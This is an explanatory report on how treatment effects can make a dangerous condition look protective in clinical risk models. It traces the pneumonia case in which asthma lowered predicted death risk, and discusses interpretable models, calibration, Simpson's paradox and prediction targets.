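# Risk factors that look protective because of treatment: the asthma and pneumonia case in clinical prediction

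## Predicting who needs hospital care, and explaining the prediction

Clinical prediction models estimate how likely a patient is to suffer some outcome. One standard use is to help a doctor decide whether a person with pneumonia should go into hospital or recover at home. Researchers build most of these models from the records of past patients, whose outcomes reflect the treatment they received as well as their disease. A model fitted to these records can confuse the two effects, so a dangerous condition may appear protective. Such a condition is a *treatment-confounded risk factor*, which in this report means a patient characteristic that triggers extra care, which in turn distorts or reverses the link the model learns between the characteristic and the outcome.

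### Home or hospital

When a patient catches pneumonia outside hospital, the doctor must decide early where to treat them and which antibiotic to start with (Hatton, Atkin and colleagues, 2026, *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support*). Treatment at home costs less, keeps the patient away from hospital infections, and is what most patients prefer. But the disease is dangerous, and about one in ten patients admitted with it in the UK die in hospital.

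The American guideline *Diagnosis and Treatment of Adults with Community-acquired Pneumonia* (Metlay, Waterer and colleagues, 2019) recommends that doctors combine their own judgement with a score, the Pneumonia Severity Index (PSI). Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) derived the index from the records of 14,199 adult inpatients in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*. A doctor adds up points for age, certain other diseases and abnormal findings, such as 20 for low blood sodium and 10 for fluid around the lung. According to MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)*, a total of 90 or less usually means a risk of death below 5% and advice to treat at home, while 91 or more means a risk of at least 5% and advice to admit. Two randomised trials across several centres found that doctors who used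 the index could safely treat a larger share of patients at home. The American Thoracic Society's 2025 update, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia*, covers four other questions, so the 2019 advice on where to treat patients still stands.

Metlay and colleagues note that the index may underestimate how ill younger patients are, and that a patient who is confused or cannot keep food down may need hospital care whatever the score. Hatton and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a score of this kind estimates the chance of death within 30 days. The doctor needs to know how much the patient stands to gain or lose by being in hospital, and the two can differ widely for the same patient.

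Machine learning can provide the same aid in finer detail. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, very probably the same records behind the PSI, since the count matches and Fine helped with the data. In this model, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. They attribute this to the more intensive care that asthmatic patients received; nobody thinks that asthma itself helps a person survive a lung infection. A doctor who relied on the prediction to send asthmatic patients home would take away the care that made their risk look low.

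### Training and testing a risk model

The data form a table with one row per patient. Most columns hold *inputs*, the facts available at the time of prediction. Caruana and colleagues had 46 inputs, including age, sex, asthma, heart rate, blood test results and chest X-ray findings. Another column holds the *outcome label*, which records the event the model should predict. Here the event was death, and 1,542 patients (10.86%) had died.

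Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. None of the 46 inputs records what treatment a patient went on to receive in hospital, so the model cannot distinguish a mild illness from a severe one that doctors treated well. It therefore estimates *risk under usual care*, the chance of the outcome given the treatment such patients ordinarily received. But an admission decision requires *risk under a stated treatment*, such as the chance of death if the patient were sent home.

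A flexible model can overfit its training data, fitting chance patterns as well as real ones. Researchers therefore measure performance only on a *held-out test set* of patients set aside before training. In the pneumonia data, 9,847 patients were used for training and 4,352 for testing.

The most common test score is the *AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best of the five models that Caruana's team tried had an AUC of 0.857, which means it ranked nearly 86 of every 100 such pairs correctly. The weakest had an AUC of 0.843, so the difference between a plain method and an elaborate one was between one and two pairs in a hundred.

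AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. If its predictions were accurate, halving them all would make them wrong without changing the AUC. A model should therefore also be tested for *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of about 10%, about ten in a hundred should die. Calibration matters when doctors use a cut-off to decide whom to send home. If they used the halved predictions with a cut-off of 5%, they would send home patients whose real risk is just under 10%. A well-calibrated model can still rank patients poorly. For example, a model that gives every patient the same 10.86% risk matches the overall death rate exactly but has an AUC of 0.5.

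Doing well on both counts is solid evidence that a model will estimate risk well for similar patients, in similar hospitals, under doctors with similar habits. It is much weaker evidence for anything beyond that. The test patients come from the same records as the training patients, and the same kind of care shaped their outcomes. If asthma went with better survival in the training data because of intensive treatment, it did so in the test data too, and a model that uses the pattern scores higher. The score is also an average over thousands of patients, so errors in a small group barely change it. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) warn in *Interpretable machine learning* that errors can be much larger for one class of cases.

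### The scale on which the models add

Many risk models add up contributions from factors such as age and blood pressure. Probabilities are awkward to add because they have to stay between 0 and 1, so the models add contributions on the *log odds* scale. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A total score *s* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

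| Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% |
| −4 | 1.8% |
| −3 | 4.7% |
| −2.2 | 10% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 73% |

A patient with a score of 0 is very sick, and the average patient in the pneumonia data scores roughly −2.2. Adding one point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting score. It raises the risk by about one percentage point for a patient at −5, and from 10% to 23% for a patient at −2.2. A contribution of −0.3 lowers the average patient's risk from 10% to about 7.6%, but would barely change the risk for a patient at −5.

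### Kinds of model

A *rule learner* searches the records for if-then statements that sort patients by outcome. Researchers first noticed the asthma pattern in such a rule. Murdoch and colleagues reproduce a list of rules for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The list, derived from 12,586 patients, predicts who will have a stroke within a year. It has seven lines, and anyone can apply it by hand, working down until a line fits the patient. Patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body stop at the first line, with a risk of 58.9%. A 75-year-old whose only listed condition is a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain) stops at the third, with a risk of 23.8%. A 75-year-old with none of the listed conditions reaches the last line, with a risk of 8.7%.

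*Logistic regression* multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results on the log-odds scale. The weight on asthma is a single positive or negative number that is easy to find. But each extra year of age has to add the same amount between 30 and 31 as between 80 and 81. One way around this is to divide an input into ranges and give each range its own weight. Medical experts in the 1990s pneumonia project divided age into ten ranges, from 18–39 up to 89 and over. However, someone has to choose the ranges, and the model treats all values within a range the same.

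A *generalized additive model*, or *GAM*, keeps the addition and drops the straight lines:

log odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, and each f is a curve learned from the data during training. This curve, called the input's *shape function*, shows how many points each value of the input adds to or subtracts from the score. In the model that Caruana and colleagues fitted, the curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero around 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the baseline risk is 10%, a patient who is average in every other respect has a risk of about 8% up to age 50 and about 14% at 86. For a yes-or-no input such as asthma, the curve has only two values. The training procedure shifts each curve to average zero over the training patients, so positive values raise the risk and negative values lower it.

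Sometimes the effect of one input depends on another. In the same data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer cannot represent this. A *GA2M* is a GAM with added terms for a limited number of input pairs, each of which a reader can inspect as a coloured map with one input along each side. The method fits the single curves first, then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for, and keeps the few that account for the most. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and therefore 1,035 possible pairs, of which it kept ten, making 56 terms in all. The *explainable boosting machine*, or *EBM*, is a later implementation of the same design.

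The remaining kinds of model are harder to inspect. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the inputs. *Boosted trees* are long sequences of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and a *random forest* is an average over many trees grown on different random samples of the patients. The curves of a GA2M can also be built from boosted trees, but each tree may use only one input or one pair, so all the trees that use age alone add up to a single curve for age. Without that restriction, every tree can mix several inputs, and no single curve shows how the model uses age. A *neural network* passes the inputs through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Such a network may contain thousands of weights, and after the first layer none of them applies to asthma alone.

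### Two ways to explain, at two levels

Murdoch and colleagues divide methods of explanation by when they are used. Some restrict the model's form in advance so that people can read the model directly, as with rule lists, logistic regression and additive models. Others, called *post hoc* methods, extract information from a finished model of any kind.

The usual post hoc tool for clinical risk models is the *feature attribution*, a measure of how much one input moved one prediction. The most common way to compute it is *SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a model has two inputs, old age and low blood pressure. Old age alone adds 0.4 to the average score, low blood pressure alone adds 0.2, and the two together add 1.0. Age contributes 0.4 if it enters first and 0.8 (1.0 minus 0.2) if it enters second. SHAP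 averages over the possible orders, so age gets 0.6 and blood pressure gets 0.4. The attributions always add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score. With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to compute, so programs use shortcuts or sampling. They also need a stand-in value for each input that has not yet entered, and different stand-ins give different attributions.

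Much of this procedure is unnecessary for a plain additive model, because each input contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which inputs are added. In the usual version of SHAP, an input's attribution is the height of its shape function at the patient's value.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *global explanation* describes the whole model, and an *individual explanation* describes the prediction for one patient. An additive model provides both. Its full set of curves is the global explanation. For an individual explanation, a program reads the height of each curve at the patient's values and sorts the results. Caruana and colleagues did this with a second model, which predicted return to hospital within 30 days and had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read through. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from 40 inpatient stays in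 total (+0.31) and 19 in the past year (+0.30). SHAP starts from individual predictions, and analysts build a global explanation by plotting or averaging the attributions over many patients. The most common summary averages the sizes of the attributions and ignores their signs, so asthma's rank shows how strongly it affects predictions but not whether it raises or lowers them.

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Murdoch and colleagues use the term *descriptive accuracy* for how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. A shape function loses little descriptive accuracy because its curve is part of the model, whereas an attribution for a neural network reduces the network's complicated behavior to one number per input. Even a perfectly accurate explanation shows only the correlations the model learned from the records. Caruana's team caution against interpreting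 their own curves causally. Adding or removing an input and retraining the model can change the curves for the other inputs, even though the patients are the same.

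## The pneumonia project and its asthma rule

The best-known account of the asthma rule is about a page long and comes from the 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, published about twenty years after the events. Caruana had worked on the project. The project's own papers, from 1995, 1997 and 2005, confirm some parts of the story, but he is the only source for the rest.

### The patients

The Cost-Effective Health Care project at the University of Pittsburgh brought doctors from a large pneumonia study, the Pneumonia Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT), together with machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. As Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, the goal was a model that could identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Ideally, it would need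 only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper.

Their data came from MedisGroups, a commercial database covering 78 hospitals in 23 American states. Among 772,000 patients admitted between July 1987 and December 1988, the team found 14,199 adults who came from home or a nursing home with pneumonia as their main diagnosis. They excluded people with HIV and anyone hospitalized in the previous week. The database held over 250 findings, and clinicians on the team chose 46 with a known or suspected link to death (Ambrosino and colleagues count 47).

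Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the same records in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They point out that the database stored a zero both for a normal finding and for an unrecorded one, so the patients "without asthma" include an unknown number whose notes did not mention it either way. The findings are also the most abnormal from the first 48 hours in hospital. A drop in blood pressure on the second day, for example, comes too late for the decision to admit and may already have been affected by treatment, although Ambrosino and colleagues describe the findings as facts that an emergency doctor would typically have.

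All 14,199 patients were inpatients, so the records contain no one a doctor had sent home. Cooper and colleagues note that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home.

### The rule learner

Ambrosino and colleagues used two programs. The first, RL, searched the training records for if-then rules that predicted either "low risk", meaning the patient survived the hospital stay, or "high risk". One of the two rules they print as examples classifies patients as low risk if they are under 23 and have a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. The other classifies patients as high risk if their systolic blood pressure is below 60. The second program, OP, then chose a subset of the rules. When rules put a patient in different classes, OP added up the strengths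 of the rules for each class and chose the class with the larger total.

The team could make OP weight one error, labelling a patient who died as low risk, more heavily than the opposite error, labelling a survivor as high risk. With equal weights, the chosen rules labelled 98.9% of the test patients low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. With the first error weighted 30 times as heavily, the rules labelled 1,521 patients (35%) low risk, and 15 of them died. This met the project doctors' target of a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk.

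Those 1,521 patients had all received hospital care. Anyone who uses the rules to send people home has to assume that inpatients with a very low death rate would do no worse as outpatients. Ambrosino and colleagues stated this assumption and planned to check it against the PORT study's data, which included outpatients. Cooper and colleagues made the same assumption two years later, for what they called pragmatic reasons. The assumption fails for any group of patients who did well because of their hospital care.

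Neither paper contains an asthma rule. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among the inputs but do not mention it again. By 1997, RL had produced 738 candidate rules, and OP built six models from them, each with between 90 and 427 rules. Cooper and colleagues print only the same two examples as before.

The missing wording matters because RL's rules assigned patients to a class, and about 89% of all patients survived. A rule of the form "if asthma, then low risk" could be right about most asthmatic patients even if they died as often as everyone else. Whether it meant that asthma went with *lower* risk depends on the rule's strength score, which took account of how common each outcome was. Neither paper gives the formula for that score.

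### Eight methods with similar error rates

Cooper and colleagues compared the rule learner with seven other methods, including logistic regression, a neural network, and a nearest-neighbour method that used the outcomes of the 400 most similar past patients. They used each model to select a given share of the test patients as the most likely to survive, then counted how many of those selected had died. When they selected about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, for every model. At every share between 10% and 60%, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

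A difference of one percentage point is large when the error rates range from almost zero to about 3%. In repeated random splits of the data, the error rate at the 30% level averaged 0.9% for neural networks and 1.5% for the nearest-neighbour method. But no model differed reliably from logistic regression on the original test set. Cooper and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the model and the level. Logistic regression had a small unfair advantage because its builders had also looked at the test patients when they chose its inputs.

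The neural network and the nearest-neighbour method took all 46 inputs, so both included asthma. Other models used as few as six. Cooper and colleagues name five inputs shared by all the models whose inputs they tabulate: cancer, breathing rate, altered mental state, blood urea nitrogen and blood pH. Asthma is not among the five, so at least one of those models did not use it. The neural network had about 600 weights, and the team already considered it a weakness that the network was hard to inspect.

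Caruana and colleagues describe neural networks as the project's most accurate models and cite an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match the results for 2,287 PORT patients in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), where the outcome also included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. In that paper, logistic regression scored 0.829 with 800 training patients but only 0.774 with 1,601, which suggests a fitting problem, and a set of rules scored 0.851. For the 14,199 MedisGroups patients, Caruana and colleagues put the networks' lead over logistic regression at about 0.02, though the table they cite for this has no neural network row. The team therefore gave up much less accuracy by choosing a readable model than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests.

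### The decision against neural networks

Caruana and colleagues report that the rule learner learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. They do not say which one. The larger dataset is more likely, because the PORT models predicted a broader outcome than death and the rule set in the 2005 paper does not use asthma.

Caruana added details in a 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The team asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting, and the doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so asthmatic patients would have received fast and aggressive treatment. They thought this treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients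 in general.

The team reasoned that if the rule learner had learned the pattern, the neural network, a more flexible model trained on the same patients, had surely learned it too. They knew of ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. But according to Caruana and colleagues, they worried that the network might contain other patterns of the same kind that nobody had noticed. Their example was pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low risk and advise sending them home.

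So the team went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the error was in a single negative weight, which the team could set to zero or make positive.

None of the project's three papers records this decision, so the evidence for why the team rejected the networks comes from Caruana's later writing. In 2005 the team, including Caruana, estimated how much American hospitals would save by using a neural network to decide whom to admit, and did not mention the asthma rule. This does not contradict the story, because making the estimate put no patients at risk.

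### The same patients, twenty years later

In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues applied newer methods to data from the same 14,199 patients and kept the original training and test sets.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.857 |

Much of the GA2M's lead came from using exact values for numerical inputs. When the researchers replaced these with the ranges that medical experts had defined in the 1990s, the model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

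In the GA2M, asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. This is the strongest evidence in the case, because a different method found the same pattern in records that the project's papers describe in detail. It shows that asthmatic patients died less often than their other clinical findings would suggest. Caruana and colleagues graph the effect but do not give its size as a number. Neither they nor the earlier papers report how many of the 14,199 patients had asthma, or how many of those died.

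The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and get more of it. They would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. Nobody had recognised either pattern in the 1990s. Caruana explains in the 2017 abstract that the rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain.

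These two suspicions have less support than the one about asthma. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues listed the chest-pain input as *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If that is what the input records, it is a poor indicator of whether a patient was already under a doctor's care for something else. The suspected factors have also changed, since Caruana names heart disease in his 2017 talks where the 2015 paper has chronic lung disease.

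Some of the other curves reflect how hospitals tested patients and recorded the results. Most patients have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and the model associates that zero with low risk. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked well. For heart rate, 91% of patients have a zero, and there are no recorded values between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because the database coded that range as normal. The researchers discovered this only when they looked into the curve's odd shape.

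The curve for age has small upward jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 reflects retirement, which may change how active people are, what insurance they have and how soon they see a doctor. The jump at 86 is harder to explain. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, knowingly or not, in a way that raises their risk. If so, this would be the reverse of the asthma pattern, with less care making a group look worse than its illness alone would. But the estimates are less certain at that age, so the jump may instead be an artifact of the fitting. When the researchers fitted a GAM with smoother curves to the same patients, such details tended to disappear, so readers of that model would not have seen them and could not have questioned them.

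Whether a pattern like the asthma one is an error depends on how the model is used. A hospital deciding which patients to send home should not keep the asthma term, but an insurer forecasting deaths among patients under ordinary care should, as Caruana points out, because it makes the forecast more accurate.

### How the explanation changed in the retelling

Caruana told the story again in the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017) and in a later interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. Other researchers, including Murdoch and colleagues, repeated it. In every account, asthmatic patients received better care than others, but the accounts differ on what that care was and how many patients received it.

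| Account | Care that asthmatic patients received |
|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues, 2015 | "usually" admitted directly to intensive care |
| Caruana, abstract, February 2017 | "probably" admitted to hospital at once, "possibly" to intensive care; also sought help sooner |
| Caruana, slides, August 2017 | aggressive treatment, "often" in intensive care; also sought help sooner |
| Murdoch and colleagues, 2019 | "all" treated aggressively |
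| North Carolina Medical Journal, interview | sought help at the first symptoms and received high-quality care; no mention of intensive care |

The February 2017 abstract is the most cautious version and the only one that describes the conversation with the doctors. In it, the doctors offer a likely explanation based on their general experience of how hospitals handle asthma, not on a count from the records. The 2015 paper presents the same explanation as a fact about the data, without a figure or a source.

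The project's 1995 and 1997 papers do not report how often asthmatic patients received intensive care, and the 46 inputs from MedisGroups do not include intensive care. The PORT study recorded both asthma and intensive care, but the 2005 paper does not report the figure either.

Prompt admission to hospital, one part of the explanation, also fits the MedisGroups data poorly. Every patient in the database was in hospital, so admission alone cannot set the asthmatic patients apart. But if doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, the asthmatic inpatients would have been less ill on average than the rest, and a smaller share of them would have died even with identical treatment. The 46 findings would account for some of that difference in severity, though probably not all of it.

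Caruana and colleagues also write that asthmatic patients have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. This may well be true, but a database of inpatients cannot confirm it. To find out whether extra care explains the pattern, researchers need studies that recorded patients' treatment.

### What a single case can support

Like a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail, the pneumonia project can prove that something happens but cannot establish how often. People who read one model found a rule that contradicted medical knowledge, and the rule gave them good reason to distrust a second model they could not read.

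The team was well placed to notice the problem with the asthma rule. The rule was one short statement about a disease widely known to be dangerous for the lungs, and Caruana remarks that nobody needed a medical background to question it. Doctors who could suggest an explanation attended the project's meetings. Even so, the team did not notice similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain in the same data.

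The case is also famous because somebody noticed the rule. Reviewers who overlook a misleading factor have no story to tell, so well-known examples will make reading a model look more reliable than it is. In the interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana claims that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. He has worked on such models since the 1990s and may be right, but his claim is about how common the errors are, not how often reviewers catch them. To measure that, researchers would have to know in advance which errors a model contains and count how many of them the reviewers find.

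## Why an accurate model can rank endangered patients as safe

A correctly trained model can predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. This happens when its predictions match the death rates in hospitals where asthmatic patients receive much more effective care than other patients.

### The condition for a reversal

Suppose that doctors can give a patient either ordinary care on a ward or intensive care. For any group of patients, let *u* be the risk of death if all of them received ward care, *p* the share whom doctors treat intensively, and *d* the average reduction in risk that intensive care brings to those it reaches. The death rate in the records is then

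observed risk = u − p × d

A model trained on the records estimates this number, which is the group's risk under usual care. With the subscript 1 for asthmatic patients and 0 for the others, asthma looks protective when u₁ − p₁d₁ is smaller than u₀ − p₀d₀. Rearranged, the condition is

p₁d₁ − p₀d₀ > u₁ − u₀

The right-hand side is the extra danger that comes with asthma under ward care. The left-hand side is the extra protection that asthmatic patients get from intensive care. Asthma looks protective exactly when the extra protection is larger than the extra danger. The figures in this example are invented:

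| | Asthmatic patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with ward care (u) | 20% | 12% |
| Risk with intensive care | 6% | 5% |
| Reduction from intensive care (d) | 14 points | 7 points |
| Share treated intensively (p) | 90% | 20% |
| Observed death rate (u − p × d) | 7.4% | 10.6% |

Asthma adds 8 percentage points to the risk of death under ward care. Intensive care lowers the death rate by 12.6 points among asthmatic patients and by 1.4 points among other patients. That 11.2-point difference exceeds the 8 points of added risk, so asthma appears to lower risk by 3.2 points. Asthmatic patients die more often than other patients under either kind of care but less often overall, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox.

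Asthma looks protective in this example only because doctors gave intensive care to a larger share of asthmatic patients than of other patients. If they gave it to the same share of both groups, asthma would look dangerous whatever that share was. If they gave it to 67% of asthmatic patients and still to 20% of the others, the two groups would die at the same rate. At 50%, the asthmatic patients' death rate would be 13%, and asthma would appear to add 2.4 points of risk instead of 8. Someone reading that model would see asthma raising risk, as expected, and have no reason to suspect a problem, although the model would understate the danger by more than two thirds.

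### Calibrated, and wrong for sending patients home

A model that used asthma as its only input would predict a 7.4% risk of death for asthmatic patients and 10.6% for everyone else. The model is perfectly calibrated, because about 74 of every 1,000 asthmatic patients do die, both in the training data and in any test set from the same hospitals. A larger dataset would only make the same two estimates more precise.

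Now suppose a hospital sends home every patient with a predicted risk below 8%. All the asthmatic patients go home and all the others stay. If home is no safer than a ward, at least 200 of every 1,000 asthmatic patients die instead of 74. The rule also takes intensive care away from the group that benefits twice as much from it.

The prediction of 7.4% holds only while doctors keep treating 90% of asthmatic patients intensively, and the new rule ends that practice. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about models that predict cancer outcomes in general. Their predictions depend on doctors making the same treatment decisions as before, but the models are introduced to change those decisions. More data or a more flexible method would not solve this problem.

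### Mediator or confounder

Asthma leads doctors to give intensive care, and the care prevents deaths. This makes care a *mediator*, a step on a causal path from asthma to death. A *confounder* is a common cause of two things, which makes them go together even if neither affects the other. Intensive care does not cause asthma, so it cannot confound the link between asthma and death, and the name *treatment-confounded risk factor* does not, strictly speaking, fit asthma. Asthma raises the risk of death through its effect on the lungs and lowers it through the doctors' response, and the model learns the sum of these two effects.

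The correct word also depends on the question. In a study of whether intensive care saves lives, asthma is a confounder because it affects both who gets the care and who would die without it. Writers on the pneumonia case often use the term loosely. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) calls the treatment policy a confounding factor, although its glossary uses the term only for a common cause. The name used here keeps the everyday sense of *confound*, to mix up, because the model's number for asthma mixes the effect of the disease with the effect of the care.

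In *confounding by indication*, the reason for giving a treatment makes the treatment look harmful. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes, the model gives a risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The likely explanation is that earlier high blood pressure, which is not among the model's inputs, both raised patients' risk and led doctors to prescribe the medication. The pneumonia model has the opposite problem, because asthma, a dangerous condition, looks protective as a result of the treatment that follows it.

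The two errors need different remedies. A full record of how ill each patient was would remove the confounding in PREDICT. The asthma reversal would remain, because doctors would still treat two equally ill patients differently if only one had asthma.

### Other routes to the same sign

Several other mechanisms can make asthma look protective, and the negative term in the model looks the same whichever of them produced it.

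The pneumonia records cover only inpatients, and the choice of whom to admit can make asthma look protective even if all patients receive the same treatment. Suppose half of pneumonia patients, with or without asthma, have a mild case and half a severe one. Asthmatic patients die in 3% of mild cases and 24% of severe ones, and other patients in 2% and 20%. Doctors admit every severe case and every asthmatic patient, but only a quarter of the mild cases without asthma. Then 13.5% of the admitted asthmatic patients die, against 16.4% of the other admitted patients. Asthma therefore looks protective in the hospital's database even though it raises the risk of death in both mild and severe cases.

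Epidemiologists call this *collider bias*. Asthma and severity both lead to admission, so they become linked among admitted patients even if they are unrelated in the population. Van Geloven and colleagues describe how it could arise in data from covid apps. If people who rarely exercise and people with symptoms are both more likely to use the app, exercise will seem to raise the risk of infection among its users. In the pneumonia example, a model that also had severity as an input would show asthma as harmful again.

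Caruana has suggested that asthmatic patients may also come to hospital sooner. Their pneumonia would then be at an earlier stage when doctors first examine them, so *u₁* itself would be low, and a low prediction would be partly right about their condition on arrival. Sending such a patient home would be less dangerous than in the intensive care example, but the patient would still lose the benefit of early hospital treatment.

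Gaps in the records can also make asthma look less dangerous than it is. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 asthmatic patients die, a rate of 12%. Some arrive too ill to give a medical history, and nobody records the asthma of 50 of those who die. The records then show 950 asthmatic patients and 70 deaths, a rate of 7.4%. In the pneumonia database, a zero could mean either that the patient didn't have asthma or that nobody recorded it, so this possibility is hard to rule out.

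Finally, a risk factor can look protective because of the other inputs in the model. Van Geloven and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 17 million adults in the UK, in which current smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of covid. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it attributed part of the harm from smoking to those diseases. Policy-makers at first took smoking to be protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies. The pneumonia model could have a similar problem. Asthma can cause fast breathing, so the same breathing rate may indicate milder pneumonia in a patient with asthma than in one without.

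### Wrong question, wrong target or bad data

Commentators agree that nobody should use the asthma prediction to send patients home, but they disagree about what the error was. According to Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, the model predicted survival with usual inpatient care, but its users wanted to know patients' chances of survival at home. The project relied on the assumption that these chances would be similar for low-risk patients, but they differed for patients with asthma.

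Lasko and colleagues accept that the readable model of 2015 was useful because it exposed the problem. They object to then changing the asthma term by hand instead of pointing out that the model was designed for the wrong question. The invented example supports their objection, because setting the asthma term to zero would give asthmatic patients a predicted risk of about 10%, when their risk under ward care is 20%. The prediction for the other patients would also be too low, at 10.6% instead of 12%, because some of them received intensive care too.

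The criticism is a little harsh, because Caruana also says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. His point that the unrepaired model suits an insurer is a good argument against blaming the data. If the same model is right for an insurer but wrong for an admitting doctor, the problem is a mismatch between the prediction and its use.

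Chen and colleagues blame the data, which they say the treatment policy had altered. Lasko and colleagues concede that the data were distorted for the question of whether to send patients home, but they deny that this was the core problem. The data would be more to blame if the pattern arose because they included only admitted patients, because an insurer that also covers patients treated at home would then get wrong forecasts too.

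Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, attributes the error to the choice of what to predict. He sees no reason to doubt the outcome labels, which recorded actual deaths. But the doctors wanted to compare patients as if all of them received the same quality of care, and those labels do not show that. He calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. More data from the same hospital would not reveal it, because the hospital would still be treating asthmatic patients differently.

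Tal compares clinical models to atomic clocks. The definition of the second assumes a caesium atom free from outside disturbance, which no laboratory can achieve. Physicists therefore estimate how far each clock departs from the definition rather than treat any one clock as exact. Tal wants developers of clinical models to do the same, by reporting accuracy against the target doctors have in mind, with a margin for uncertainty.

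"The same care" is still an imprecise target, because the risks depend on which care everyone gets. In the invented example, asthmatic patients have a risk of 20%, compared with 12% for other patients, if everyone gets ward care. If everyone gets intensive care, the risks are 6% and 5%. Tal acknowledges that doctors may need a separate prediction for each treatment. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know that patient's risk both at home and in hospital. The account by Lasko and colleagues is more useful here because it starts from that decision and holds whichever mechanism produced the asthma term.

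### Four meanings of a patient's risk

The phrase "this patient's risk" can refer to several quantities. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, distinguished four that a model can target when some patients start a treatment after the prediction. They illustrated them with 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis. The outcome was death within ten years and the treatment was a kidney transplant. These are their estimates for a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, from a deliberately simple model:

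| Target | What the model estimates | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Death, with transplants available as in the past | 43% |
| Composite | Either death or a transplant | 95% |
| While untreated | Death before any transplant | 34% |
| Hypothetical | Death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |

The "ignore treatment" target is risk under usual care, which is also what the pneumonia models estimate. A doctor who used the 43% to decide whether this patient needed a transplant would repeat the asthma error, because the figure already reflects the benefit of transplants given under usual care. Van Geloven and colleagues conclude that only the hypothetical target can inform a decision to start a treatment. Predictions of the other kinds become inaccurate once doctors treat new patients differently from past ones.

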